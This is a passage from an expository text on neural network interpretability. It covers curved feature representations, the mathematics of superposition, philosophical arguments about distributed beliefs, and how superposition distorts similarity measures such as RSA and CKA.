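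A curve can also keep many values distinguishable using vectors of similar length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so accurate linear prediction does not show that the counts lie along a line. Along a single ray, some vectors would have to be far longer than others to keep all 150 counts distinguishable.

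Extra dimensions also make rotation possible. One part of the model rotates the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The inner product of the rotated count and the line width then peaks when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were a single number, the inner product would be proportional to their product, which has no such peak.

A small experiment partly confirms that bending helps readouts. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer model to name the largest number so far in a sequence, which requires both comparing numbers and identifying the largest. They proved that the most efficient arrangement for comparison alone is a single ray, with larger numbers further out. But all points on a ray have the same direction, so a linear readout with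 no constant terms would give the same answer for every number.

The trained model arranged the numbers on a curve whose long axis followed their order and accounted for 70% of the variation. Hindupur, Fel and Ba replaced the long-axis component of one number's vector with that of a larger number. At 40% of the relevant positions, the model then kept choosing the altered number after a bigger one had appeared, but it almost never misnamed the altered number. When they instead replaced everything except the long-axis component, the model named the other number 92% of the time, with little effect on comparison. The model therefore used the long axis mainly to compare numbers and the rest of the vector mainly to name them.

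This explains why the model needs a second dimension, but not why the curve bends. A straight line that misses the origin would also have allowed both operations, and a similar curve appeared even when they removed the problem with the ray by adding constant terms to the readout. They suggest that the shape may come from the data instead. Not every task needs the whole curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers mainly by their positions along single directions, even though its number vectors lie on a curve.

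### Distance through the bend and distance along it

When a feature's values lie along a curve in activation space, straight-line distance is an unreliable guide to how closely two values are related. Suppose a layer stores $z$ on one axis and $4z-4z^2$ on another. The values 0, 0.5 and 1 then lie at (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). The straight-line distance from the first point is 1.12 to the second and 1.00 to the third, so the two extremes are closer to each other than either is to the middle. Along the curve, these distances are 1.16 and 2.32, so the third point is twice as far from the first as the second is, which matches the spacing of the values themselves.

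Distance along a curve that does not cross itself always orders the values correctly, but it preserves proportions only if the second hypothesis also holds. That hypothesis fails in this example because the first quarter of the values takes up about a third of the curve's length.

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same effect in a trained model. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then turns positive again, so two distant counts can seem more alike than two closer ones. Similarly, for dates in the OpenAI model, cosine similarity stopped tracking calendar distance when the dates were far apart, while path lengths still correlated with it at 0.97. Representational similarity analysis usually relies on straight-line distances or correlations, so it can rate two values as similar because the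 curve bends back towards itself.

Path lengths are harder to measure, because researchers must estimate them by linking neighbouring points in a finite, noisy sample. If two stretches that are far apart along a curve pass close to each other, a single false link between them creates a short cut and makes many of the estimated distances far too small. Modell and colleagues report that researchers often have to remove such links by hand, which requires some idea of the shape the points should form.

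## How superposition stores more features than there are dimensions

A ring of weekdays takes up two or three dimensions, but a language model has to represent much more than the day. Adler and Shavit (2024) mention in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they had probably missed most of the model's features. A layer has only thousands of dimensions, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If every feature has its own direction, many of the directions must overlap.

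### Overlap and recovery

Suppose, to keep things simple, that each of $N$ features has one fixed direction. The activation vector is then

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Lucas Prieto and colleagues. A set of features is in superposition if:

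1. each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single decoder, meaning a function from the activation vector back to the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

The usual measure of recovery is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. It is 0 for a decoder that does no better than always predicting the feature's average.

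Overlap does not have to make recovery harder, as an example adapted from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows. Suppose the direction for "about cats" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.8, 0.6), so that their cosine is 0.8. A readout with weights (1, −1.33) gives 1 for cats and 0 for happiness, and one with weights (0, 1.67) gives 0 for cats and 1 for happiness. Both features can be recovered, but two features would fit into two dimensions even without overlap. Most researchers use "superposition" to mean that a decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions.

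### Units that respond to several features

Many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is a popular explanation of these "polysemantic" units, but it is not the only one. Suppose two features have a unit each, and we rotate the layer by 45 degrees:

| Feature | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
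| B | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

After the rotation, each feature changes both units. But a rotation leaves all angles unchanged, so the two directions still do not overlap.

Polysemantic units can also arise in networks with at least as many dimensions as features. In work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), described by Shi and colleagues, random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same unit, and training that favoured sparse activity kept them there. Interpreting units is also unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that most strongly activated random directions and found coherent themes about as often as they did for real neurons. To establish superposition, researchers therefore have to examine the feature directions and test how many features they can recover.

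### Two features on one line

The smallest case of superposition has two features, A and B, and one dimension. Let their values, $f_A$ and $f_B$, each independently equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If A has the direction +1 and B has the direction −1, the layer's single number is $h=f_A-f_B$.

| A | B | Probability | $h$ | Readout with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | Neither |
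| 1 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | B |
| 1 | 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | Neither (wrong) |

The best linear prediction of A is $p+h/2$. If $p$ is 0.01, it gives 0.51 when only A is active, which is about half of what it should be, and −0.49 when only B is active. To find how much of A's variance it explains, write $v=p(1-p)$ for the variance of each feature. The covariance of A with $h$ is $v$, and the variance of $h$ is $2v$, so

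$$R^2=\frac{v^2}{v\cdot 2v}=\frac{1}{2}$$

Making the features rarer does not help, because $p$ has dropped out.

The readout with a threshold takes $\max(0,h)$ for A and $\max(0,-h)$ for B. This operation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, is called a ReLU and is common in neural networks. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$, so

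$$R^2=1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)}=1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0.89 when $p$ is 0.1, 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Storing A alone and always answering "no" for B gives a total squared error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the shared code, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of 50 when $p$ is 0.01.

A linear probe may therefore explain only half of a feature's variance even when the layer stores that feature almost perfectly. The probe's score also depends on the metric. If researchers check only whether $h$ is above 0.5, they identify A correctly on every input except those with both features.

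The linear readout does badly because B pushes the reading for A down by 1 whenever B is active. This is interference. In general, a readout along feature $i$'s own direction gives

$$w_i\cdot h=\|w_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other active features. The Gram matrix, which contains the inner products $w_i\cdot w_j$ for all pairs of features, therefore determines how much each feature interferes with the others. In the example, its only off-diagonal value is −1, the largest overlap in magnitude that two unit vectors can have. This overlap is harmless as long as the features are never active at the same time, because a ReLU removes negative interference.

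### Toy models and their polygons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such codes without anyone designing them. They generated lists of independent features, each of which was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list to a few dimensions with a matrix $W$, whose columns are the feature directions, and then tried to rebuild it:

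$$h=Wf,\qquad \hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The training error weighted some features more heavily than others. Without the ReLU, a model with five dimensions always kept the five most important of its twenty features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were usually active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. The overlapping features first appeared in opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example, and later in other arrangements.

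Shi and colleagues list these shapes, along with the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. The fraction is $\|w_i\|^4/\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2$, which is 1 when the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Inner products | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
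| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

In the triangle, all interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and any single feature is recovered exactly. Two features active together are each recovered at half strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when none is active, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases. The pentagon also has some positive interference, since an active feature adds 0.31 to the readings for its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes this but also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

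The pentagon also shows that a ring in a trained network need not reflect an order among the features. Its five features are independent and have no such order. The ring forms because the network fits five directions into a plane.

These shapes may be specific to the experiment. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic error measure, studied by Scherlis and colleagues in 2022, tends to form one large block of shared directions rather than many small polygons, and that correlated features can form clusters and rings instead. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks. Their model does show that training can favour overlapping directions when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear.

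### How wide a layer has to be

In large spaces, overlaps can be small. For $N$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the average squared inner product of two different directions is at least

$$\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}$$

With a million features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum mean squared inner product between unit feature directions is about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical inner product of 0.03. Adding millions more features would hardly change this minimum, and random directions come close to it. The main constraint is therefore the number $k$ of features active at once, rather than the number stored, because the small disturbances from active features add up.

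Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if one fixed linear readout per feature must keep its error below $\varepsilon$ for every combination of up to $k$ active features, with values between −1 and 1. Random feature directions give an upper limit. If the inner product between any two directions is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ in magnitude, then $k$ active features disturb a reading by less than $\varepsilon$ in total. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have inner products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must grow as $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, with an additional factor of $\log N$ to keep every one of the many pairs within the bound.

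They also proved that one cannot manage with many fewer dimensions. Their lower bound is proportional to $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{N}{k}$, and it holds even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions, as they did for cats and happiness. The proof uses a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Since the layer has $d$ dimensions, the table has rank at most $d$, and a low-rank table with entries near 1 on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. The same is true of any large enough subset of the features, so interfering pairs occur throughout the table. Counting them shows that at least one readout responds noticeably to $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so an input with exactly those $k$ features active gives that readout too large an error.

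Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not change this growth rate. Garg and colleagues require the readouts to succeed on every combination of features, and for a ReLU to give a higher output whenever a feature is present, the linear score it receives must already be higher. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU improved performance averaged over inputs but still failed when both features were active.

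Two ways of relaxing the problem reduce the required width:

| Readout | What it guarantees | Width needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear readout per feature | Small error on every combination | Between $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{N}{k}$ and $k^2\log N$ |
| One fixed linear readout per feature | Small error on a given combination, with high probability | $k\log N$ |
| Sparse optimization | Exact recovery of every combination | $k\log\frac{N}{k}$ |

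The middle row comes from Vompa (2026), *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. If the directions are random, interference from different features mostly cancels, and its typical size grows as $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. For a million features, ten active at once and an error below 0.5, the formula in Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 25,800 dimensions, while Vompa's gives about 1,530 for a 99% chance of success without noise. With twenty features active, the figures are about 103,000 and 3,060. These widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. The lower figures seem more relevant to language models, which need to do well on ordinary text rather than on every possible combination of features. But the features in real text are not random, so neither formula predicts how many features a given layer holds.

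Sparse optimization looks for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed vector. It relies on few features being active at once, which is also what makes superposition possible. It requires solving a new problem for each input, which a single layer cannot do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a similar procedure over several steps, but trained transformers may not do so. If they do, they could use features that linear probes and ordinary sparse autoencoders would miss.

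### Storing features and computing new ones

A network also has to compute new features from those it has stored, which takes more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit consider networks that receive superposed features and must output $M$ new ones, such as "A and B are both present" for each of $M$ pairs. Storing these outputs, if they are sparse, takes only about $\log M$ dimensions, but computing them takes at least about $\sqrt{M\log M}$ neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs would need about 20 dimensions to store and at least about 4,500 neurons to compute.

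The number of features a layer can compute is limited because its weights have to specify which pairs to combine. Writing down an arbitrary ordered list of $M$ pairs takes about $M\log M$ bits. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a few bits, $n^2$ must be at least about $M\log M$. So $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, although they can store exponentially many. This bound applies to a network design that has to work for any list of pairs, with the weights set to suit the list. A network built for one particular task can be smaller.

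It is less clear how readily training finds ways to compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues recount a recent dispute about networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that such a network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, and took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the task accidentally mixed the features together and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task. With ordinary squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors very heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled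 all 100 approximately.

A successful probe does not show that a network uses the feature the probe detects. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that in suitable untrained, random networks, a linear readout can recover "A and B" for every pair of features.

### Many beliefs in the same weights

Philosophers discussed a different kind of superposition three decades earlier. In the early 1990s, Tim van Gelder argued that a representation is distributed when one state represents many contents over the same resources. The connections for "likes onions" in Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's example are distributed in this sense. After the network has learned that chimpanzees like onions and gorillas do not, its four connections have weights (0, 0, 1, −1), and no connection belongs to just one of the two facts.

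In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate states that can act one at a time. In their example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back by train, so Clouseau could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about which belief led him to this conclusion, or whether both did.

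Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It learned them all and also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data. Many of its connections and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each connection or unit helps store many propositions. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur played a part in a given answer. When they trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed throughout from the first network's, and no identifiable part held the new fact. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them, but they did not claim that it does.

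*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument that uses neural network models to conclude that beliefs do not exist. Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins suggested in reply that a belief is a point in activation space. For instance, "Dogs have fur" sets the four hidden units to (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues answered that we keep beliefs for years without thinking of them, while a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to reach that point. But the same weights produce all such dispositions, so one cannot be causally active while the others are inactive.

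Andy Clark's reply does not require separate parts. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich explains that, on Clark's account, a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a crash and calls for help would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that this test fails when another cause could have produced the same result. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that his belief about the train had no effect.

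This is a familiar problem for counterfactual accounts of causation, and it would arise even if Clouseau's beliefs were stored as separate sentences. We could deal with it by asking what Clouseau would have concluded with neither belief, then with each one alone. A difficulty more specific to networks is removing one belief while leaving the others intact, because including or omitting a single proposition in training changes weights throughout the network.

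Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden code that kept the propositions separate. Feature directions are a partial example of such a code. If a layer has a direction for "mentions a month", we can check whether that feature is active on a given input, and remove it to see whether the answer changes. But these features are superposed in activations, and Ramsey and colleagues were mostly concerned with superposition in weights. The weights always store everything the network has learned, while an activation vector lasts for one input and contains only the features active on it. Finding separate features in an activation vector therefore does not show that the weights store separate beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues were right that a network has only one activation pattern at a time, but that pattern can be the sum of several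 feature directions, and so can carry several contents at once.

### Composition and superposition

Hinton and colleagues' apes showed another benefit of distributed codes, which is that learning about one item spreads to similar ones. It is tempting to think that a distributed code gets this benefit and extra capacity together. Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, argues that they come from two different strategies that compete for the same space. The argument uses codes for coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 possible objects:

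| Code | Units | How it encodes a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One unit for "red circle" |
| Compositional | 8 | One unit for "red" and one for "circle" |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as 0110 |

In the compositional code, a red circle is 1.41 from a red square and 2 from a blue square. Objects with more in common are therefore closer together, and a later unit can respond to anything red. The local code puts all pairs of objects at the same distance. The dense code needs the fewest units, but if we assign its patterns arbitrarily, its distances do not reflect what the objects have in common, and a linear readout usually cannot pick out a colour.

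Olah explains the conflict by counting patterns. With $m$ on-off units there are $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so at most $m$ such features fit. If features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so about $2^m$ of them fit. Sparse features lie between these extremes because most of their combinations never occur, and the code can use the patterns this frees to store other features.

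Composition supports structural resemblance by placing objects that share properties close together, whereas packing in unrelated features can undermine it by bringing objects with nothing in common close together. A superposed code in a trained network may do both, so we can't assume that two activation vectors are similar because they represent similar things.

### Which part of the vector does the matching

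Treating whole activation vectors, rather than single units, as the vehicles of representation avoids the problem that one unit serves many features. But the same problem arises if one vector carries many contents. The vector for "Monday" in a French sentence represents a day, a language and much else, so it is unclear which part of it should match the structure of the week.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1 in the first two of three dimensions, with Monday at (1, 0, 0), and the feature "in French" adds (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the vector. Thursday in a French sentence is then 1 away from Thursday in an English one, but neighbouring days in English are only 0.87 apart. The whole vector for the English Thursday is therefore more like the one for the English Friday than the one for the French Thursday.

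To remove everything except the day, we would have to split the vector into features, and there may be more than one way to do that. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions that limit the choice. If features are sparse and occur in enough different combinations, any dictionary with even one direction fewer must use twice as many features to describe some input. This result assumes that a short list of features is the right description, and we would still have to find that list.

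Another approach is to look at what later layers use. If a later layer uses only the angle in the first two dimensions, the French Thursday appears at (−0.30, 0.43), which is closer in angle to Wednesday than to Thursday. This layer would get only three of the seven days right in French. A different layer might subtract 0.75 times the third coordinate from the first, which exactly cancels the contribution of "in French" and puts both Thursdays at the same point on the ring. Both layers receive the same activation vectors, but only the second gets a clean match with the week.

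This suggests how one vector can have several structural correspondences. One readout can map both Thursdays to the day, while another maps each to its language. For the first readout, the internal relation is the distance between its outputs rather than between whole vectors. The network itself must use the readout, or we risk imposing a structure, as with the ring of fruits.

When there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout can cancel every other feature. The readout for the day of the week will shift whenever an overlapping feature is active, so its match with the week may hold for familiar combinations of features and fail for unusual ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they often occur together. The overlap helps a readout when a text is about Christmas in December but could cause errors when it is about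 Christmas in July.

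## What superposition does to measured similarity

A readout for the day of the week can cancel some of the other features in an activation vector. But measures such as RSA compare whole activation vectors, so every overlap between feature directions affects the measured similarity. This effect can be large even with only three features in a plane.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose three features have directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

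$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

An input with features 1 and 2 has the activation vector $w_1+w_2=(0.5,\,0.87)$, which is exactly $-w_3$. An input with only feature 3 has the vector $w_3$. The two inputs have nothing in common, so we might expect a cosine of 0, but their activation vectors are exact opposites. Here are some other pairs, with each input's features also written as a list of 1s and 0s:

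| First input has | Second input has | Cosine of feature lists | Cosine of activation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The second and third pairs look equally dissimilar in activation space, although only the third pair shares a feature. An input with all three features has the activation vector (0, 0), the same as an input with none.

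Only that last case loses information. When one or two features are active, a readout with a ReLU can still identify them, as in the triangle of the toy models, but the similarities are misleading even then.

### How overlaps enter the comparison

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this does to standard measures. They write the activation vector as $y=Az$, where $z$ lists the values of $n$ features and the columns of $A$ are the feature directions in $m$ dimensions. The inner product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ is then

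$$y_i\cdot y_j=(Az_i)^{\top}(Az_j)=z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j=z_i^{\top}G\,z_j$$

where $G$ is the Gram matrix. In words, we pair each feature of the first input with each feature of the second, multiply their values and weight the product by the overlap of their directions. For the first pair in the table, the two overlaps are −0.5 each and add up to −1. If all the directions had length 1 and were at right angles, $G$ would be the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Only features present in both inputs would then count.

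The tables in RSA often hold distances (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*), but Liu and colleagues use inner products and assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Under these assumptions, the average entry in each table is close to 0. The covariance between the tables for networks $a$ and $b$ is therefore the average of

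$$(z_i^{\top}G_a z_j)(z_j^{\top}G_b z_i)$$

over pairs of inputs. Because the features are uncorrelated, $z_jz_j^{\top}$ averages to the identity matrix. This leaves $z_i^{\top}G_aG_bz_i$, whose average is $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $G_aG_b$. The same steps give the variance of each table, so the correlation is

$$\rho\approx\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

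This is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. The features themselves have dropped out.

The same formula holds for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Linear CKA subtracts each network's average activation vector, tabulates the inner products between all inputs' activations, and takes the cosine of the two networks' tables. Unlike RSA, it includes each input's inner product with itself, but this makes no difference with enough inputs.

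Gram matrices can differ even without superposition. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that both measures are sensitive to the scaling and duplication of features. Suppose two networks each give the same ten features perpendicular directions, but one network encodes one feature three times as strongly. That network's Gram matrix has a 9 and nine 1s on the diagonal, while the other's has ten 1s. The score is $18/(\sqrt{90}\sqrt{10})=0.6$, although both networks encode the same features without interference.

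### Identical features and a score of 0.09

Suppose two networks encode the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, with each network using its own random directions of length 1. Every diagonal entry of both Gram matrices is 1. The other 999,000 entries in each matrix are overlaps with a typical size of 0.1, positive or negative at random. The overlaps in one network are unrelated to those in the other.

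When we multiply the matrices entry by entry, the products of the overlaps mostly cancel, so the numerator of the formula is about 1,000. In the denominator the overlaps are squared, so they cannot cancel. Each is small, but together they add 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 to the 1,000 from the diagonal, where the networks agree. The score is therefore 1,000/10,990, or about 0.09.

For directions with independent Gaussian entries, Liu and colleagues' result becomes

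$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

which is also 0.09 here. Their simulations with 1,000 features agreed closely with the theory, whether 2 features were active at once or 64. The number of active features does not appear in the formula, although it largely determines whether a decoder can recover them.

We can also apply the formula to a single network and the structure of its features, which Liu and colleagues do not do. If we set one Gram matrix to the identity, the table for that side simply records how much the inputs' features have in common. The score for a random code is then the square root of the earlier one:

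$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n+1}}=\sqrt{\frac{100}{1101}}\approx0.30$$

A perfect table of the similarities among the inputs' features would therefore correlate only modestly with the network's own similarity table, even if every feature could be recovered from the network.

Choosing better directions would hardly help. With $m$ dimensions, $G$ has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, so its cosine with the identity matrix is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, or 0.32 in this example. The three directions at 120 degrees reach their limit of $\sqrt{2/3}=0.82$.

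These figures depend on the assumption that features are uncorrelated and vary equally. If a few features vary much more than the rest, they dominate the similarities, and a network that keeps their directions perpendicular can score well above the limit. Averaging the vectors for "Monday" over many sentences has a similar effect, because it removes most of the variation in other features. A weekday ring can therefore be clear in the averages even if interference dominates the similarities between individual sentences.

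### Accurate distances with a low correlation

A random code can score this low even though random directions nearly preserve the distances between sparse vectors. This property, called restricted isometry, is one of the conditions under which a decoder can recover sparse features exactly. When $k$ of $n$ features are active, sparse optimization needs a width of $k\ln(n/k)$, up to a constant factor. For 10 active features out of 1,000, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 46.

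Suppose each input has 10 of the 1,000 features, all with a value of 1. Two randomly chosen inputs share no features about 90% of the time and exactly one about 9% of the time. The distance between their feature lists is $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ in the first case and $\sqrt{18}\approx4.24$ in the second, a difference of 5%. A random code in 100 dimensions typically changes a distance by about 7%, which is more than the difference that one shared feature makes.

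The inner products give the same answer as the formula. The number of shared features has a standard deviation of 0.31 across pairs of inputs, while interference adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1. The correlation is therefore about $0.31/\sqrt{0.31^2+1^2}=0.30$.

Inputs that share most of their features still look similar under superposition. If two inputs share nine of their ten features, the distance between their feature lists is only 1.41, and an error of 7% will not make them look unrelated. Measures that depend only on which inputs are closest may therefore be less affected by superposition than correlations over all pairs, as long as the data contain such close pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar but leave the mathematics to future work.

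### Fewer shared features and a higher score

Superposition can also make similarity scores rank pairs of networks incorrectly, which is a bigger problem than low scores alone. Liu and colleagues tested this by simulating pairs of networks that had 1,000 features each and shared 70% to 100% of them. They held one network's width fixed and varied the other's. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features had to represent them in fewer dimensions.

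The formula for random codes extends to this case. If the networks share a proportion $u$ of their $n$ features, the score is about

$$u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a+n+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{m_b}{m_b+n+1}}$$

Two networks that share all 1,000 features score 0.20 when their widths are 450 and 150, while two that share only 700 features score 0.22 when both widths are 450. Anyone comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the second pair has more in common. The widths match one of the simulated settings, in which about 50 features were active at a time.

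### Comparing recovered features

If the features are recoverable, we could compare them instead of the activations. Liu and colleagues first tried this where they knew the right answer. They trained an encoder and a decoder together to compress and restore 1,024 sparse features, using a rule that kept only the 32 or 64 largest outputs. Two such systems with different random starting weights learned different directions. The more they compressed, the worse a linear regression predicted one system's activations from the other's. When the regression used the restored features instead, its $R^2$ stayed near 1 until there were too few dimensions to recover the features.

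Liu and colleagues then trained a separate ordinary SAE on each system's activations. With enough dimensions, a regression between the two SAEs' features scored well above one between the raw activations, and came close to the score for the restored features. But they had set the dictionary size and the number of active features to their true values, which nobody knows for a real network.

In their last test, Liu and colleagues made 1,260 comparisons between layers of pretrained image models from two families, DINO and CLIP. In most cases, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of one layer predicted the activations of another better than the first layer's raw activations did. They take this as a sign of superposition. It is weaker evidence than their simulations, because they trained the SAEs partly to reconstruct each layer's activations from the other layer's code. The SAEs also gave the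 regression twice as many inputs as the raw activations did. Either could improve the predictions even if the models had no superposition.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, had already found a similar problem with measures that pair up individual units. If each unit in one network encodes one feature and each unit in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the best match has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. Unlike RSA and CKA scores, scores from these measures can also drop when a representation is rotated, so a low score is not enough to show superposition.

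Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy models to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Using SAE features instead of units raised the matching score for the two larger sizes but lowered it for the smallest, perhaps because the two smallest models had kept different features. The results for real image networks were also mixed:

| Comparison | Effect of using SAE features |
|---|---|
| Two ResNet50 networks, middle layer, matching score | Lower |
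| Two ResNet50 networks, deep layer, matching score | Higher |
| Two vision transformers, both layers tested, matching score | Higher |
| ResNet50 and human brain scans, linear prediction | 13.9% better |
| Vision transformer and human brain scans, linear prediction | 3.5% better |

The brain comparisons used SAE features only for the network. When Longon and colleagues regressed one network's SAE features on another's, the scores were usually lower than those for raw activations. They suspect that the two SAEs' errors added up. They also acknowledge that an SAE might construct new features instead of recovering the network's own, so a higher score does not establish that superposition had hidden a match.

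### Similarity by chance

Measured similarity can also be too high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA gives unrelated networks positive scores that grow roughly in proportion to their width divided by the number of inputs. Random vectors in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so each input resembles itself and hardly any other. Two such layers therefore have similar tables of pairwise similarities even if the layers are unrelated.

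Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA when we pair the inputs of two networks at random. With $T$ inputs, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_a D_b}}{T-1}$$

where $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the networks' effective dimensions, a count that is highest when activity varies equally in all directions. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with an effective dimension of 100 score 0.10 by chance, and two with 500 score 0.49.

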